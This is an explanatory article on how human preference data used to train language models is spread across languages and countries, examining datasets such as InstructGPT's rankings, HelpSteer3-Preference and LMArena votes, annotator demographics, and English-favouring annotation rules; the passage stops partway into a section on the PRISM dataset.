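# How human preference data is distributed across the world's languages

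## What is preference data, and what does its language mean?

Preference data records which of two or more answers a judge preferred. The answers come from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and the judge is usually a person paid by the developer. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a model to give the sort of answer that judges preferred. The best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Most of the preference data that outsiders can inspect is in English, which fewer than one in five people speak.

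### A single comparison

One item of preference data is a comparison: a prompt, two answers to it and a choice. Here is an invented one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My aunt is staying with us and keeps rearranging the kitchen. How do I get her to stop? |
| Answer A | Thank her for helping, then ask if she could leave the one shelf you use every morning. She will probably take the hint about the rest. |
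| Answer B | Tell her today. Say that it is your kitchen, that you can't find anything, and that you want things left where they are. |
| Choice | A is better than B |

The annotator, the person who makes the choice, can pick only from the candidate responses on the screen. An annotator who thinks an aunt may rearrange whatever she likes cannot record that opinion here unless the project lets annotators reject both responses.

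Projects often record more than which answer an annotator preferred. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia had annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Three to five people rated each pair independently, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a dataset can look several times larger if its makers count pairs instead of prompts.

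### From choices to a trained model

A language model starts out able only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before the later stages of training. Given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that had gone through those later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

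For InstructGPT, those later stages began with about 40 contractors writing example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked answers from OpenAI's models, and the company trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that annotators would probably like. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage, in which no person judged the answers, is one form of preference tuning, which means training a language model to give answers like the preferred ones. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3,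 which has 175 billion.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers, and d for the difference r(A) − r(B). The probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of that difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose a reward model gives the tactful answer about the aunt a score of 2 and the blunt one a score of 1. The difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 will choose the tactful answer. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator chose the tactful answer and 1.31 if they chose the blunt one. The developer adjusts the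 model to lower the average penalty.

The score depends on the prompt and the answer, and the formula has no term for the annotator. If 73 people in 100 prefer tact and 27 prefer bluntness, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1, and preference tuning then pushes the model towards tact for every user, including those who prefer bluntness. The choice of annotators therefore matters a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

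They also tested how well those preferences carried over to other annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were used in training. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new annotator's choices nearly as well as another annotator would have. This suggests that the models would also work for new contractors from the same pool. But because all the groups had passed the same screening test and judged the same, almost entirely English, prompts, the result is little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of a Hausa speaker judging answers in Hausa.

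A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, which is partly why developers add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point during tuning. A reward model trained only on English comparisons will still score an answer in Tagalog, but nobody has checked that score against a Tagalog speaker's choice.

Developers can also do without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the tuning step just described, which rewards high scores and penalizes straying from the starting model. For any set of scores, that problem has a known best solution, which can be rearranged to express an answer's score through the language model itself. The score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the tuned model's probability for the answer divided by the starting model's, plus a term that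 is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so this term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments where the model had ranked the pair in the wrong order. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens the procedure to supervised learning, in which a model trains on fixed examples. The method needs much less computing but still relies on the comparisons, so any skew in their language also enters the model this way.

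### What preference data is not

Figures about the languages of AI training data often describe pretraining text rather than comparisons between answers. Pretraining text is most of the text a model is trained on, and consists of web pages, books and other documents from which the model learns to predict the next word. *How well does AI speak your language?*, a short World Bank article from August 2026, reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. This figure describes what people have published online and doesn't show which languages people have used when comparing two chatbot answers.

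Preference data also differs from example answers, each of which pairs a prompt with one good answer, often written by a person. Training on these examples is called supervised fine-tuning. An example shows the model what to write, whereas a comparison shows it which of two possible answers is better. A company could collect example answers in fifty languages and comparisons in only one, and still accurately describe its training data as multilingual.

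The language figure for InstructGPT covers more than preference data. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 96% of their data was English, though the true share may be 99% or more because the software that identified the languages made mistakes. The figure covers about 110,000 instructions, including those used for the example answers and the rankings, and those used for the final tuning, which had no human labels. It is good evidence that the comparisons were overwhelmingly English, but it is not a count of comparisons.

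Much recent training uses no human preferences. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model automatically when its answer passes a check, and Lambert describes RLHF as now one component among several. Preference data is still used where no such check exists. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation and gets either a brisk or a sympathetic reply. Both replies contain usable advice, so the choice between them is about manner, which varies across languages and their speakers.

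### Five things that "the language of the data" can mean

Rowena, an invented annotator, lives in Manila. She grew up speaking Tagalog, went to school partly in English and now rates chatbot answers for an American client. She judged the comparison about the aunt. Some years later she moves to Toronto and rates answers in Tagalog for the same client.

| What "language" may refer to | Rowena in Manila | Rowena in Toronto |
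|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | English | Tagalog |
| Language of the candidate responses | English | Tagalog |
| Language of the instructions to annotators | English | English |
| Annotator's first language | Tagalog | Tagalog |
| Annotator's country | Philippines | Canada |

Suppose an annotator compares English answers while living in the Philippines, then moves to Canada and compares Tagalog ones. A count by country assigns her English work to the Philippines and her Tagalog work to Canada. A count by prompt language puts the early work under English, but doesn't record that she learned her manners in another language. She may have preferred a tactful English answer because that is how she would speak to an aunt in Manila, in which case a reward model will treat tact as a feature of good English answers. Or she may have guessed what an American client would want, and the comparison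 alone cannot show which reason applied.

The instructions matter because annotators apply the client's criteria as well as their own taste. In its guidelines for evaluating InstructGPT, for instance, OpenAI warned annotators that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. These warnings, written in English, depended on someone at the company anticipating the problem.

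Rowena's first job has close counterparts in real projects. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their annotators, 19 replied, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Each group is three or four people, so the percentages are rough. The paper lists 36 languages besides English among the prompts, including Esperanto and Tibetan but not Tagalog or Bengali. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 3.2% of the annotators for the dataset's general part were in the Philippines, and the guidelines required them to skip any task that needed fluency in a language other than English.

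In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the prompt, the answer and the annotator's justification can be in different languages. The prompts are in 13 languages other than English, and annotators had to be fluent in the prompt's language but justified each choice in English. Wang and colleagues told them to deduct four points on a five-point clarity scale for a Japanese reply to a Chinese prompt, but only two for an English reply, because "it is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". A comparison labelled "Chinese" can therefore contain an English answer that annotators prefer.

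The language of the candidate responses is the most informative of the five for judging what a model will learn, because preference tuning makes those responses more or less likely. Dataset makers more often report the language of the prompt, which is usually the same.

### Speakers, shares and scarcity

The world has more than 7,000 living languages, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), which takes its count from the 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a reference catalogue. The count includes languages that nobody now speaks as a first language but that a community still identifies with. The table below lists the ten languages with the most speakers in the same edition of Ethnologue. Its last column assumes a world population of 8.3 billion.

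| Language | First-language speakers (millions) | Second-language speakers (millions) | Total (millions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 372 | 1,121 | 1,493 | 18.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 988 | 194 | 1,183 | 14.3% |
| Hindi | 347 | 264 | 611 | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 487 | 75 | 561 | 6.8% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0 | 335 | 335 | 4.0% |
| French | 75 | 258 | 334 | 4.0% |
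| Bengali | 234 | 43 | 274 | 3.3% |
| Portuguese | 252 | 18 | 269 | 3.2% |
| Indonesian | 78 | 177 | 255 | 3.1% |
| Urdu | 78 | 168 | 246 | 3.0% |

Bilingual people count once for each language they speak, so the shares for all languages would add up to more than 100%. The boundaries between languages are also partly conventional. Colloquial Hindi and Urdu have separate rows, although they are almost completely mutually intelligible. Nobody learns Modern Standard Arabic as a first language. Children grow up speaking Egyptian, Levantine or another variety and learn the standard at school. A dataset labeled "Arabic" may contain the standard or any of these varieties.

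A language's representation ratio is its share of a dataset divided by its share of the world's speakers. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. If 96% of InstructGPT's instructions were English and 18% of people speak English, the ratio for English is about 5.3. The ratio depends on which population is counted, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. Counting only first-language speakers, who make up 4.5% of the world, raises the English ratio to about 21. The denominator can also be a language's share of internet users. This lowers the expected share of languages whose speakers are mostly offline, so it tends to make a skewed dataset look fairer.

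A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. According to the World Bank article, languages of low- and middle-income countries can have hundreds of millions of speakers and still be scarce online. Hausa, a West African language, has more speakers than Italian (94 million versus 66 million) but only a small fraction of Italian's digital text. A language can also be low-resource for one kind of data and not another, with plenty of web pages for pretraining but almost no preference comparisons.

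## Which languages do public preference datasets contain?

Most public preference datasets contain only English. Wang and colleagues compared nine general-purpose datasets released between April 2022 and March 2025, and only two included any other language, the volunteer-produced OpenAssistant and their own HelpSteer3-Preference. Non-English comparisons also come from arenas, which are public websites where visitors put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

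### The main datasets

The first four sizes in the table below come from *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), which counts the rows of 21 public datasets. A row may hold one pair of answers, a longer ranking or part of a conversation, so these four sizes only roughly indicate the number of comparisons. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) describes IndoPref, an Indonesian dataset, and the languages in a large release from the arena LMArena. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the vote counts for that release and for Search Arena, where the models can search the web. The entry for compar:IA, the French government's arena, follows *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026).

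| Dataset | Year | Size | Judge | Languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 160,800 rows | People | **English only** | 100% |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 61,278 rows (second release) | Volunteers | 35 | About 50% |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 61,135 rows | GPT-4 | **English only** | 100% |
| Nectar | 2023 | 182,954 rows | GPT-4 | **English only** | 100% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 comparisons | People | **English only** | 100% |
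| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | People | English and 13 others | 80% |
| IndoPref | 2025 | 4,099 comparisons | People | Indonesian only | 0% |
| Search Arena | 2025 | About 24,000 votes | Site visitors | English, Russian, Chinese, German and others | About 54% |
| LMArena 140k | 2025 | About 136,000 votes | Site visitors | 126 | 52% |
| compar:IA | Since 2024 | Votes on 116 models | Site visitors | French | 0% in the votes Kargi and Salinas used |

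Some developers deliberately left out languages other than English. Nvidia's team took prompts for HelpSteer2-Preference from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered, and excluded the multilingual ones. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the team went back to ShareGPT and used prompts in other languages. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, both from late 2024, inherited the restriction by combining existing datasets, including HelpSteer2, and all their prompts are in English.

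UltraFeedback and Nectar contain no human choices. GPT-4 judged the answers, so these two datasets record one model's preferences among English texts.

Like the preference datasets, models that score answers tend to cover few languages. Anugraha and colleagues list 17 earlier systems for scoring or comparing answers. Thirteen cover a single language, three cover 6 to 13 languages, and the list gives no number for the remaining one.

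A dataset can also draw on many countries without covering many languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two datasets whose makers recruited participants by country. The University of Oxford's PRISM project recruited people from 33 underrepresented countries, but its conversations are almost all in English. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is multilingual, with about 15,000 participants in five countries. The HUMAINE dataset has 174,000 votes labelled with the participant's age, country, ethnicity and politics. Khalaf and colleagues found that its largest political groups were Democrat, Labour, Republican and independent, which suggests that many of the participants were American or British.

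Spanish is probably the second most common language in OpenAssistant. The project's own paper ranks it second, and the project's team could count the messages directly. A survey by Ziems and colleagues instead puts the dataset at 50% English, 20% German and 10% Spanish, but it gives round percentages without counts, so its figure for English is also approximate.

Accounts also differ on whether people or ChatGPT ranked the answers in Okapi, a 2023 dataset covering 26 languages. If ChatGPT did, Okapi belongs with UltraFeedback and Nectar, and its rankings don't show what speakers of those languages prefer. Until someone confirms that people did the ranking, it is safer to leave Okapi out of any count of human preferences.

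### The non-English part of HelpSteer3-Preference

Of the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, 8,063 (19.9%) are in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues report each language's share of those 8,063, and the approximate numbers below are calculated from those shares.

| Language | Share of non-English comparisons | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 2,435 |
| Korean | 10.4% | 839 |
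| French | 10.1% | 814 |
| Spanish | 10.1% | 814 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 564 |
| German | 6.2% | 500 |
| Russian | 6.0% | 484 |
| Portuguese | 5.6% | 452 |
| Italian | 5.2% | 419 |
| Vietnamese | 2.4% | 194 |
| Dutch | 2.4% | 194 |
| Polish | 2.2% | 177 |
| Indonesian | 2.1% | 169 |

Even Chinese makes up only 6% of the dataset. Since 14.3% of the world speaks Mandarin, its representation ratio is 0.42. The ratio is about 0.14 for Indonesian and 4.4 for English. The dataset also has a programming section with about 3,380 comparisons involving Python, more than it has in any human language except English.

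Hindi, Arabic, Bengali and Urdu are missing, though they are among the world's ten most spoken languages. No language that originated in Africa or South Asia is included. Hausa is missing, for example, while Italian, which has fewer speakers than Hausa, has about 419 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues sampled prompts so that each language's share roughly matched its share of ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish, which ends in April 2023. The dataset's mix of languages therefore reflects which languages those users were using with ChatGPT in its first months, not how many people speak each language.

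Annotators also expressed weaker preferences in the non-English comparisons. On the scale from −3 to 3, ratings in the multilingual part of the dataset cluster around 0, while ratings in the other parts cluster around −2 and 2, meaning that annotators usually found one answer clearly better. Wang and colleagues leave out comparisons with an overall rating of 0 when they train reward models, so they train on fewer than 8,063 non-English comparisons.

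Disagreement among annotators doesn't seem to be the main reason. After the team removed outlying ratings, agreement in the multilingual part was 0.857 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.89 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest two other explanations. One is that a different company recruited and managed the multilingual annotators, and Scale AI, which handled the rest of the dataset, may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. The other is that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, since people expected little of ChatGPT in other languages in early 2023. Easy prompts leave less room for one answer to beat another.

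A small project devoted to one language can collect far more comparisons in that language than a multilingual dataset contains. IndoPref has 4,099 Indonesian comparisons, about 24 times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference. But they come from only 522 prompts, because five models answered each prompt and their answers were paired up. HelpSteer3-Preference has one pair per prompt, so IndoPref has only about three times as many Indonesian prompts. The extra pairs help a reward model rank answers to the same prompt, but they don't add new subjects.

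### Votes on LMArena

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its "140k" release contains about 136,000 votes on 53 models that visitors cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Visitors could choose one of two answers, call a tie or mark both as bad. According to Anugraha and colleagues, the prompts are in 126 languages, with 52% in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The remaining quarter are in the other 122 languages or in unidentified languages.

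The table below compares these shares with the world's population. It assumes that Polish has about 40 million speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) provides the shares of internet users, which it credits to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. It gives no figure for Polish.

| Language | Share of votes | Share of world population | Ratio | Share of internet users | Ratio |
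|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 18.0% | 2.9 | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| Polish | 10% | About 0.5% | About 20 | – | – |
| Chinese | 5% | 14.3% | 0.35 | 19.4% | 0.26 |
| Hindi | At most 5% | 7.4% | At most 0.7 | 4.8% | At most 1.0 |

Polish is much more overrepresented than English. The figure for Hindi is an upper limit, based on the fact that Hindi is not among the four most common languages. The true figure is probably far lower, because so many languages share the last quarter of the votes.

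A few persistent visitors can raise a language's share of the votes, because since a redesign in May 2025, visitors to LMArena can ask follow-up questions and vote after each one. LMArena reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and that the longest session had 118 votes. When it reported the languages used on the new site, LMArena counted only the first vote of each session, and English still made up slightly more than half. Visitors vote anonymously and the release has no demographic information, so we can't tell how many people cast the roughly 13,500 Polish votes or where they live.

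Other papers put the English share of arena data at 54% to 58%, or higher. The figures differ mainly because researchers counted different things.

| What was counted | English share |
|---|---|
| LMArena 140k, all votes | 52% |
| Search Arena, about 24,000 votes from March to May 2025 | About 54% |
| LMArena 100k, an older release | About 58% |
| LMArena 140k, without votes in unidentified languages | Up to 59% |
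| LMArena 140k, 23 models and the four most common languages only | 71% |

The 58% comes from Kargi and Salinas, who used the older release for their main experiments. The 59% is an estimate. Anugraha and colleagues started with 135,634 votes and discarded those with no identified language, leaving 120,339. If none of the discarded votes were English, removing them raises the English share from 52% to 59%. The 71% comes from the subset that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, in which 26,172 of 37,109 votes were English. They included only the top four languages, so this figure doesn't describe the site as a whole.

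Languages other than English have few votes for each pair of models. Khalaf and colleagues' subset covers 23 models, which make 253 possible pairs, and has an average of 103 English votes per pair, 19 Polish, 14 Russian and 10 Chinese. Some of the pairs for which language seems to matter most have even fewer. English-speaking voters preferred Anthropic's Opus 4 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Polish, Russian and Chinese voters preferred Gemini. But the Chinese result is based on five votes, the Russian on ten and the Polish on 17, so chance could easily explain the difference. Chinese is the fourth most common language on the site, and most of the other 122 languages have too few votes to attempt the comparison.

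Anugraha and colleagues' training data shows roughly how few votes those languages have. The team selected about 20,400 LMArena votes and grouped the languages by how much digital text and labelled data each has. The eight languages with the most had 15,426 votes, the next 18 had 4,722, another 22 had 227, and 21 languages with still fewer resources had 33 in total. These numbers somewhat exaggerate the scarcity, because the team kept a vote only if a large language model agreed with it, and models are probably less reliable in languages they have seen little of. Still, a count of 126 languages includes many in which visitors have voted only once or twice.

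A large share of the votes are ties, which express no preference. In the older data that Kargi and Salinas used, about 40% of human votes were ties. Ties help rank models on a leaderboard, but developers cannot use them directly for training that requires a better and a worse answer.

### An older log of conversations

Some papers use a different dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to describe the users of Chatbot Arena. It is a log of a million conversations from 2023 and doesn't include which of the models' answers people preferred. In a sample of 600 conversations, Zahra and colleagues found 458 (76.3%) in English, 11 in Chinese, 10 in Spanish, and one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

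Hindi was clearly rare on the site in 2023. Only one of 600 conversations was in Hindi (0.17%), which gives a representation ratio of about 0.02. A single conversation is weak evidence for an exact figure, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, a share of about 0.9%, would give a ratio of only 0.13.

Zahra and colleagues conclude that the arena's rankings show what "English-speaking early adopters prefer". The log is indirect evidence for this, because people who chat do not always vote. The released votes are a better guide, and just over half of them are in English. Reading the difference between 76% English in 2023 and 52% in 2025 as a trend would be risky, because the 2023 figure is a share of conversations and the 2025 figure is a share of votes, and a visitor can now cast dozens of votes in one session. The site may still have become more international.

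### Which English?

A dataset that is entirely English can still favour one country's English. Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British usage in their 21 datasets, nine of which contain preferences or similar feedback, including safety ratings. They compiled 1,813 pairs of words, each matching an American form with one British counterpart. Of these pairs, 1,538 differ in spelling, like "color" and "colour", and 275 are different words, like "flashlight" and "torch". In the nine feedback datasets, they counted 4,666,867 occurrences of these words, of which 80.9% were American.

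The percentage pools all occurrences, so common words count for more than rare ones. Suppose a dataset contains "color" 90 times, "colour" 10 times, "elevator" once and "lift" four times. The American forms make up 91 of 105 occurrences, or 87%. If each pair of words counted equally, the figure would be 55%, the average of 90% and 20%.

| Dataset | Occurrences of either form | American share |
|---|---|---|
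| PKU-SafeRLHF | 178,469 | 86.9% |
| Nectar | 2,044,872 | 85.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77,332 | 84.7% |
| BeaverTails | 242,377 | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 390,601 | 82.7% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 55,193 | 79.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 488,280 | 78.9% |
| Summarize Comparisons | 176,589 | 73.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 1,013,154 | 72.4% |

Nectar supplies 44% of the occurrences. Without it, the American share falls from 81% to about 78%, so the result doesn't depend on one dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF has the highest American share, although its makers are at Peking University.

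Preference data also seems to use more American English than pretraining text does. Nayeem and Rafiei examined six pretraining collections and nine preference and feedback datasets. When each spelling pair counts equally, American spellings average between 73% and 87% in the pretraining collections and between 84% and 94% in the preference and feedback datasets. One likely reason is that models wrote most of the candidate responses, and Nayeem and Rafiei found that models default to American English. Stanford Human Preferences, which has the lowest American share of the nine, comes from online forums.

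The method probably overstates the American share a little. "Program" counts as American and "programme" as British, but British writers also use "program" for software, which chatbot users often ask about. Some British publishers also prefer "organize" to "organise". Nayeem and Rafiei removed one ambiguous pair, "mail" and "post", from their count for Summarize Comparisons, where "post" usually meant something published online. These ambiguities are unlikely to explain a ratio of four to one, especially since all 21 datasets lean the same way.

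The audit measures which words the datasets contain. It does not compare chosen answers with rejected ones, so it is not evidence that annotators prefer American spelling. Annotators may often have had no choice of spelling. Schools, newspapers and courts in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions, but an annotator in Lagos cannot choose "colour" when both answers use "color".

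## Who gives the preferences, and what do AI companies disclose?

English preference data does not always come from native English speakers or from rich countries. Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators helped train InstructGPT, and Nvidia has since used annotators in India and Egypt to judge English answers about programming. Counting the same comparisons by country can therefore give a very different distribution from counting them by language. Both counts depend on what developers publish about their annotators, and some publish much more than others.

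### Two small surveys at OpenAI

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI used human preferences to train models that summarize posts from the online forum Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons of English summaries with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired annotators through Upwork, a freelancing website, and through Scale and Lionbridge, two data vendors that recruit and manage annotators for AI developers. OpenAI sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey for both this project and InstructGPT.

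| | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who replied | 21 | 19, of about 40 |
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 0% | 22% |
| Other nationalities | 25% | 39% |
| Language of the data | English | At least 96% English |

The 2020 percentages are as rough as InstructGPT's, since they represent only nine Americans and six Filipinos. Every other nationality had one person, such as a Serbian in 2020 and a Zimbabwean in 2022. More than half of InstructGPT's annotators didn't reply, so the true shares could be quite different.

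The two surveys are also easy to mix up. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt reprint the InstructGPT results but describe the annotators as almost half American and a third Filipino, a description that fits the Reddit project.

The published results on InstructGPT's annotators cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not first language. Many of the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and most people of both nationalities grow up speaking a language other than English, so many were probably judging answers in their second language.

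OpenAI chose and trained annotators to judge as its researchers did, so InstructGPT did not necessarily learn Filipino or Bangladeshi preferences. In the Reddit project, new annotators practised on shared examples, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The instructions included a glossary of Reddit slang, which presumably helped annotators who had never used the site.

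For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. They wanted annotators who understood the sensitivities of different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive text.

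The test may have mattered less than the recruitment channels. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them. These annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the tested group did. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

InstructGPT's few non-English prompts are weak evidence of what speakers of those languages prefer. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, but Ouyang and colleagues mention that annotators sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A comparison labelled "Swahili" could therefore record the choice of someone who read both answers in English.

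The people who wrote the prompts were also an unusual group. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge biased the customer base towards the company's own networks.

### Where HelpSteer3's annotators live

Nvidia has published a much fuller account of who made the choices in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues report that more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions took part. The actual number is probably closer to 75, because the list includes two codes each for Britain (GB and UK) and Greece (GR and EL).

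The table shows where the annotators for three parts of the dataset were located. The figure for Britain in the last column is the total for its two codes.

| Country or region | General | Programming | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **57.3%** | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Britain | **16.9%** | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Canada | **10.8%** | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Australia | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Philippines | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
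| India | 2.8% | **19.9%** | 0.2% |
| Egypt | Under 0.05% | **15.4%** | 0% |
| Palestinian territories | 0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| China | 0% | 0% | **12.9%** |
| South Korea | Under 0.05% | Under 0.05% | 7.1% |
| Taiwan | 0% | Under 0.05% | 6.0% |
| France | Under 0.05% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Germany | 0% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Italy | Under 0.05% | Under 0.05% | 5.0% |

For the general part, 88% of annotators were in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, which have about 6% of the world's population. Annotators for the science and engineering part, which the table omits, were distributed almost identically, with 59% in the United States and 17% in Britain. Nvidia's general comparisons therefore seem to have come from richer and more English-speaking countries than those in OpenAI's early work.

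Annotators for the programming part needed work experience in software engineering. They were much more international, with only 36% in the same four countries, but they still worked in English.

About 24% of the programming annotators were in Egypt, the Palestinian territories, Jordan, Morocco or the United Arab Emirates, where most people speak Arabic. Another 23% were in India or Bangladesh. HelpSteer3-Preference has no comparisons in Arabic, Hindi or Bengali. Scale AI, the vendor for the programming part, could evidently reach many people who were likely to speak these languages, but Nvidia had them judge English.

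The countries in the multilingual part match the languages better, but far from perfectly. Russian accounts for 6% of the multilingual comparisons, or about 484, but Russia is not in the list of countries, so people living elsewhere must have judged the Russian answers. They may well have been native speakers who had emigrated, and their views on politics or family life may differ from those of people who stayed. Some annotators for this part were in Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, although it has no comparisons in Swahili, Hausa or any other African language. Another 2.1% were in Benin, where French is the official language, and they probably judged French answers.

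These percentages give each country's share of annotators, but some annotators may have done far more comparisons than others, so a country with 5% of the annotators could have supplied much more or less than 5% of the comparisons. The list also doesn't link countries to languages, so the annotators in the United States could have been judging Chinese, Spanish or any of the other 11 languages.

### How English enters the other languages

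Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part, recruited annotators for their fluency in the language they judged, but in practice they also needed good English. The guidelines asked for 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer and another 10 to 50 words on the choice between them, or 110 to 550 words per comparison. The explanation of each rating had to begin with a set English phrase and contain no spelling or grammatical errors, and annotators could not use a chatbot to write it.

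This requirement leaves out people who know a language well but write poor English, including many older people and many with less schooling. Their preferences may differ from those of bilingual professionals.

Having to explain their choices in English may also affect which answers annotators choose. Suppose one Korean answer contains a factual error and the other uses a level of politeness that is slightly wrong for the situation. The factual error is easy to explain in English, but the politeness problem takes longer because English has no equivalent system of verb endings. An annotator in a hurry may therefore give the politeness problem less weight. This is a guess, and testing it would require a second group of annotators to judge the same answers and explain their choices in Korean.

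The rules about which tasks to skip also favour English. In the multilingual part, annotators skipped any task that needed fluency in a language besides English and the one they were judging. A Korean user's request for help with an English letter could therefore stay in the dataset, but not a request for help with a Vietnamese one. If a prompt mixed Korean and English, a reply entirely in English carried no penalty.

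Otherwise, a reply in the wrong language lost points for clarity, but fewer if it was in English than in a third language. The guidelines said the overall helpfulness rating should fall as a result. That rating mattered most when annotators chose between two answers.

The example below shows how the rule could decide a comparison. It assumes that the full deduction applies to the helpfulness score, which ranges from 1 to 5.

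| Reply to a Chinese prompt | Helpfulness before the deduction | Deduction | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer in Chinese | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Excellent answer in English | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Excellent answer in Japanese | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The excellent English answer ranks above the weak Chinese one, which ranks above the excellent Japanese one. A reward model trained on such choices would learn that answering a Chinese speaker in English is a fault that good content can outweigh.

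There is a good argument for treating the two languages differently. More Chinese speakers can read English than can read Japanese, and some would rather have a good answer in English than a bad one in Chinese. But the guidelines are written as if the user is fluent in English, which most people in the world are not. This assumption may have been truer of the early ChatGPT users who wrote these prompts than of chatbot users now.

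The rule shows most clearly what Nvidia expected of its users. It is unclear how often the rule changed a choice, since it applied only when a model answered in the wrong language, and annotators could adapt the two example deductions to each case.

### PRISM: many countries, one language

PRISM has much more international participants for its size than HelpSteer3's general part. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries, and all spoke English.

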